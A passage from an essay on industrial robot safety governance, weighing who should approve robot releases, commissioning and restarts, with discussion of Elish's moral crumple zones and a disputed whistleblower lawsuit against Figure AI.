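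Managers at seven firms, by contrast, said they used the arm for large batches to recover its cost, and one noted that large batches allowed unmanned production. An employer who wants unmanned production will resist any rule that requires a person to approve each cycle. Agility's plan for Digit 5 to work autonomously in normal operation suggests that robot manufacturers want the same thing. Employers and manufacturers might more readily accept one approval per batch or shift, because it costs them much less.

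### Who takes the blame?

Authority over release can leave an operator responsible for events she could not control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such an operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

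Elish's main industrial example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they mistakenly believed too much water was flowing. The control room gave no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, but early headlines blamed human error.

Certification can also shift blame onto the operator. According to Elish, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the pilot is the only one left to blame. A warehouse could repeat this mistake by certifying a robot's scanner and controller, then giving a supervisor ten seconds to look at a camera view before releasing it.

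A person can become responsible for a machine's action by approving it with a single tap. Elish notes that in 2015 Tesla proposed requiring drivers to "sign off" on automatic lane changes by using the turn signal. A supervisor who approves 120 trips an hour is likewise on record as approving each one, however little time she had to check it.

Operators can also deserve some of the blame. Elish notes that soon after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The final investigation found fault with both Uber and the driver. A supervisor who watches videos instead of the aisle should still bear some responsibility, even if her employer also made mistakes.

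Limiting what each approval means would be a better remedy than taking authority away from operators. Removing their authority would not solve the problem, because a worker who presses reset on someone else's orders is still the person nearest to the accident. With limited approvals, the supervisor could vouch only that she saw no one in the aisle, the engineer that the scanners had passed their tests, and the employer that the supervisor had enough time to check.

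Employers should also automatically record what the operator's screen displayed, how long she had to decide and how many other requests were waiting, so that investigators have more than her name on a log. Blame is more likely to fall on her in the first days after a well-publicised accident. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer and not the technicians, but by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already spent months looking for the cause.

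### Who should sign a commissioning release?

Operators have the weakest claim to decide alone when a robot is being commissioned. A picker cannot learn from watching a robot for a week that its safety controller fails once in 100,000 hours. She may still know that the floor gets wet, so the employer has to combine her knowledge with that of someone who knows how reliable the controller is.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
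|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Understands the tests and failure rates | Works for a firm that wants the release |
| Engineer and operators jointly | Adds local knowledge and the consent of people at risk | Takes longer, and employers can put pressure on operators |
| Outside certifier | Has no production target | Sees the site briefly, and usually the client pays |
| Regulator | Can forbid a release and set the same minimum for everyone | Cannot assess every new tool, layout and update |
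| Software | Checks the same conditions every time | Misses whatever nobody thought to include |

A safety engineer is the obvious person to authorize a robot's release, but their expertise is little use if the firm can ignore it. This problem is part of a lawsuit against the humanoid maker Figure AI. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also claims that the company had dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

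Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots could "fracture a human skull", and describes a malfunction in which one cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, according to the newsletter The Rundown Robotics. Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* reports that he also alleges somebody weakened a safety plan after the company showed it to prospective investors and closed a major funding round.

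Figure denies the claims. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and has promised to fight the case in court, The Rundown Robotics reports. The accusations are one side's account in a legal complaint and do not prove what the robots did or why Gruendel lost his job.

Even if the claim about force is true, the robots could still be safe in some settings. A fenced industrial arm can also fracture a skull, but the fence keeps people away from it. The claim matters most for robots without barriers.

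If Gruendel's account is right, the head of safety had the job of warning executives but not the power to hold a robot back. Figure's account would make it a case about an employee's performance, which reveals little about that power. A firm could make such disputes easier to settle by adopting a written rule in advance, for example that the head of safety's refusal stands unless a named executive overrules it in writing and gives reasons. The firm could also require the board's consent to dismiss the head of safety. Customers could ask to see the record of refusals, which would show more about the head of safety's authority than the job title does.

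An outside certifier is under less pressure to approve a release because refusing doesn't risk a career at the firm, though the certifier might lose a client. The certifier also sees the site only on the day of the visit. A regulator is better placed to set minimum tests for every humanoid, and to stop firms that skip them, than to judge whether pickers in one warehouse duck under a conveyor.

Joint approval with an operator veto seems the best of these options for a first release without barriers. The engineer would have to show that the application meets the technical requirements, and the operators could refuse if the tests had missed something about their workplace. This goes further than the consultation EU law requires.

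Operators might also use a veto for reasons other than safety. A picker who expects the robot to replace her has a strong motive to find a fault with it. The procedure could therefore require operators to give a specific, testable reason. If they say the floor gets wet, the engineer repeats the stopping tests on a wet floor. If the operators and the engineer still disagree, an outside assessor could decide, and the barrier would stay in place until then.

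The opposite problem, that operators don't object when they should, may be more common. A temporary worker who wants another contract is unlikely to veto a project that her manager has promised to finish by June. An elected representative could collect objections and present them without naming anyone. People who only pass through the aisle, such as cleaners, should also have a veto, since they may face the same danger as the pickers who work there.

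### Who should decide during the shift?

Operating release depends more on current conditions, which gives people on site an advantage over engineers, certifiers and regulators. The realistic alternative to giving them authority is automatic release. "The Off-Switch Game" implies that asking a person is worthwhile when she has information the software lacks and can use it accurately enough.

An employer could give the supervisor authority over the conditions for releasing robots instead of over each trip. In the earlier example, she spent 20 minutes of every hour checking 120 trips one by one. If those trips used four aisles, she could instead check each aisle for two minutes and then open it for an hour, which would take her eight minutes an hour for all four. Software would release the robots one by one while an aisle was open. She would also have time to ask whether a cleaning crew was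 due or a new worker had started.

An aisle can change five minutes after the supervisor opens it, so the automatic protections have to be good enough to handle a person who walks in, and everybody in the aisle needs a way to close it at once. If the robots cannot safely cope with an unexpected person, the supervisor should not open the aisle, because checking each trip separately would not reliably protect that person either. The EU's conditions for remote starts also may not allow software to release the robots in this way.

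The supervisor also needs the authority to keep an aisle closed without asking a production manager first. A manager who thinks the supervisor is too cautious can challenge the decision once the robot is no longer waiting for release.

### Who should restart the robot?

After someone has entered the cell, the most important fact is whether they have come out, and that person usually knows best. Operators' claim to authority is strongest in this situation, and a personal lock enforces that authority.

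Anyone who has been inside the cell should be able to prevent a restart. But nobody, including the worker inside, should be able to authorise normal automatic operation while a person is still in the cell. The worker killed in the American cell in 2018 had asked for the restart, so a worker's consent does not make a restart safe.

After a protective stop in an open aisle, a robot that nobody has touched can resume automatically if its sensors are good enough. The supervisor of such a robot should take over only if it has fallen, hit something or stopped for an unknown reason, because its sensors may have failed in those cases.

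A cleaner who steps into a cell to pick up a dropped cloth may have no lock and may never have heard of the restart procedure. The colleague at the control panel therefore has to look for everyone in the cell, including people who have no part in the decision.
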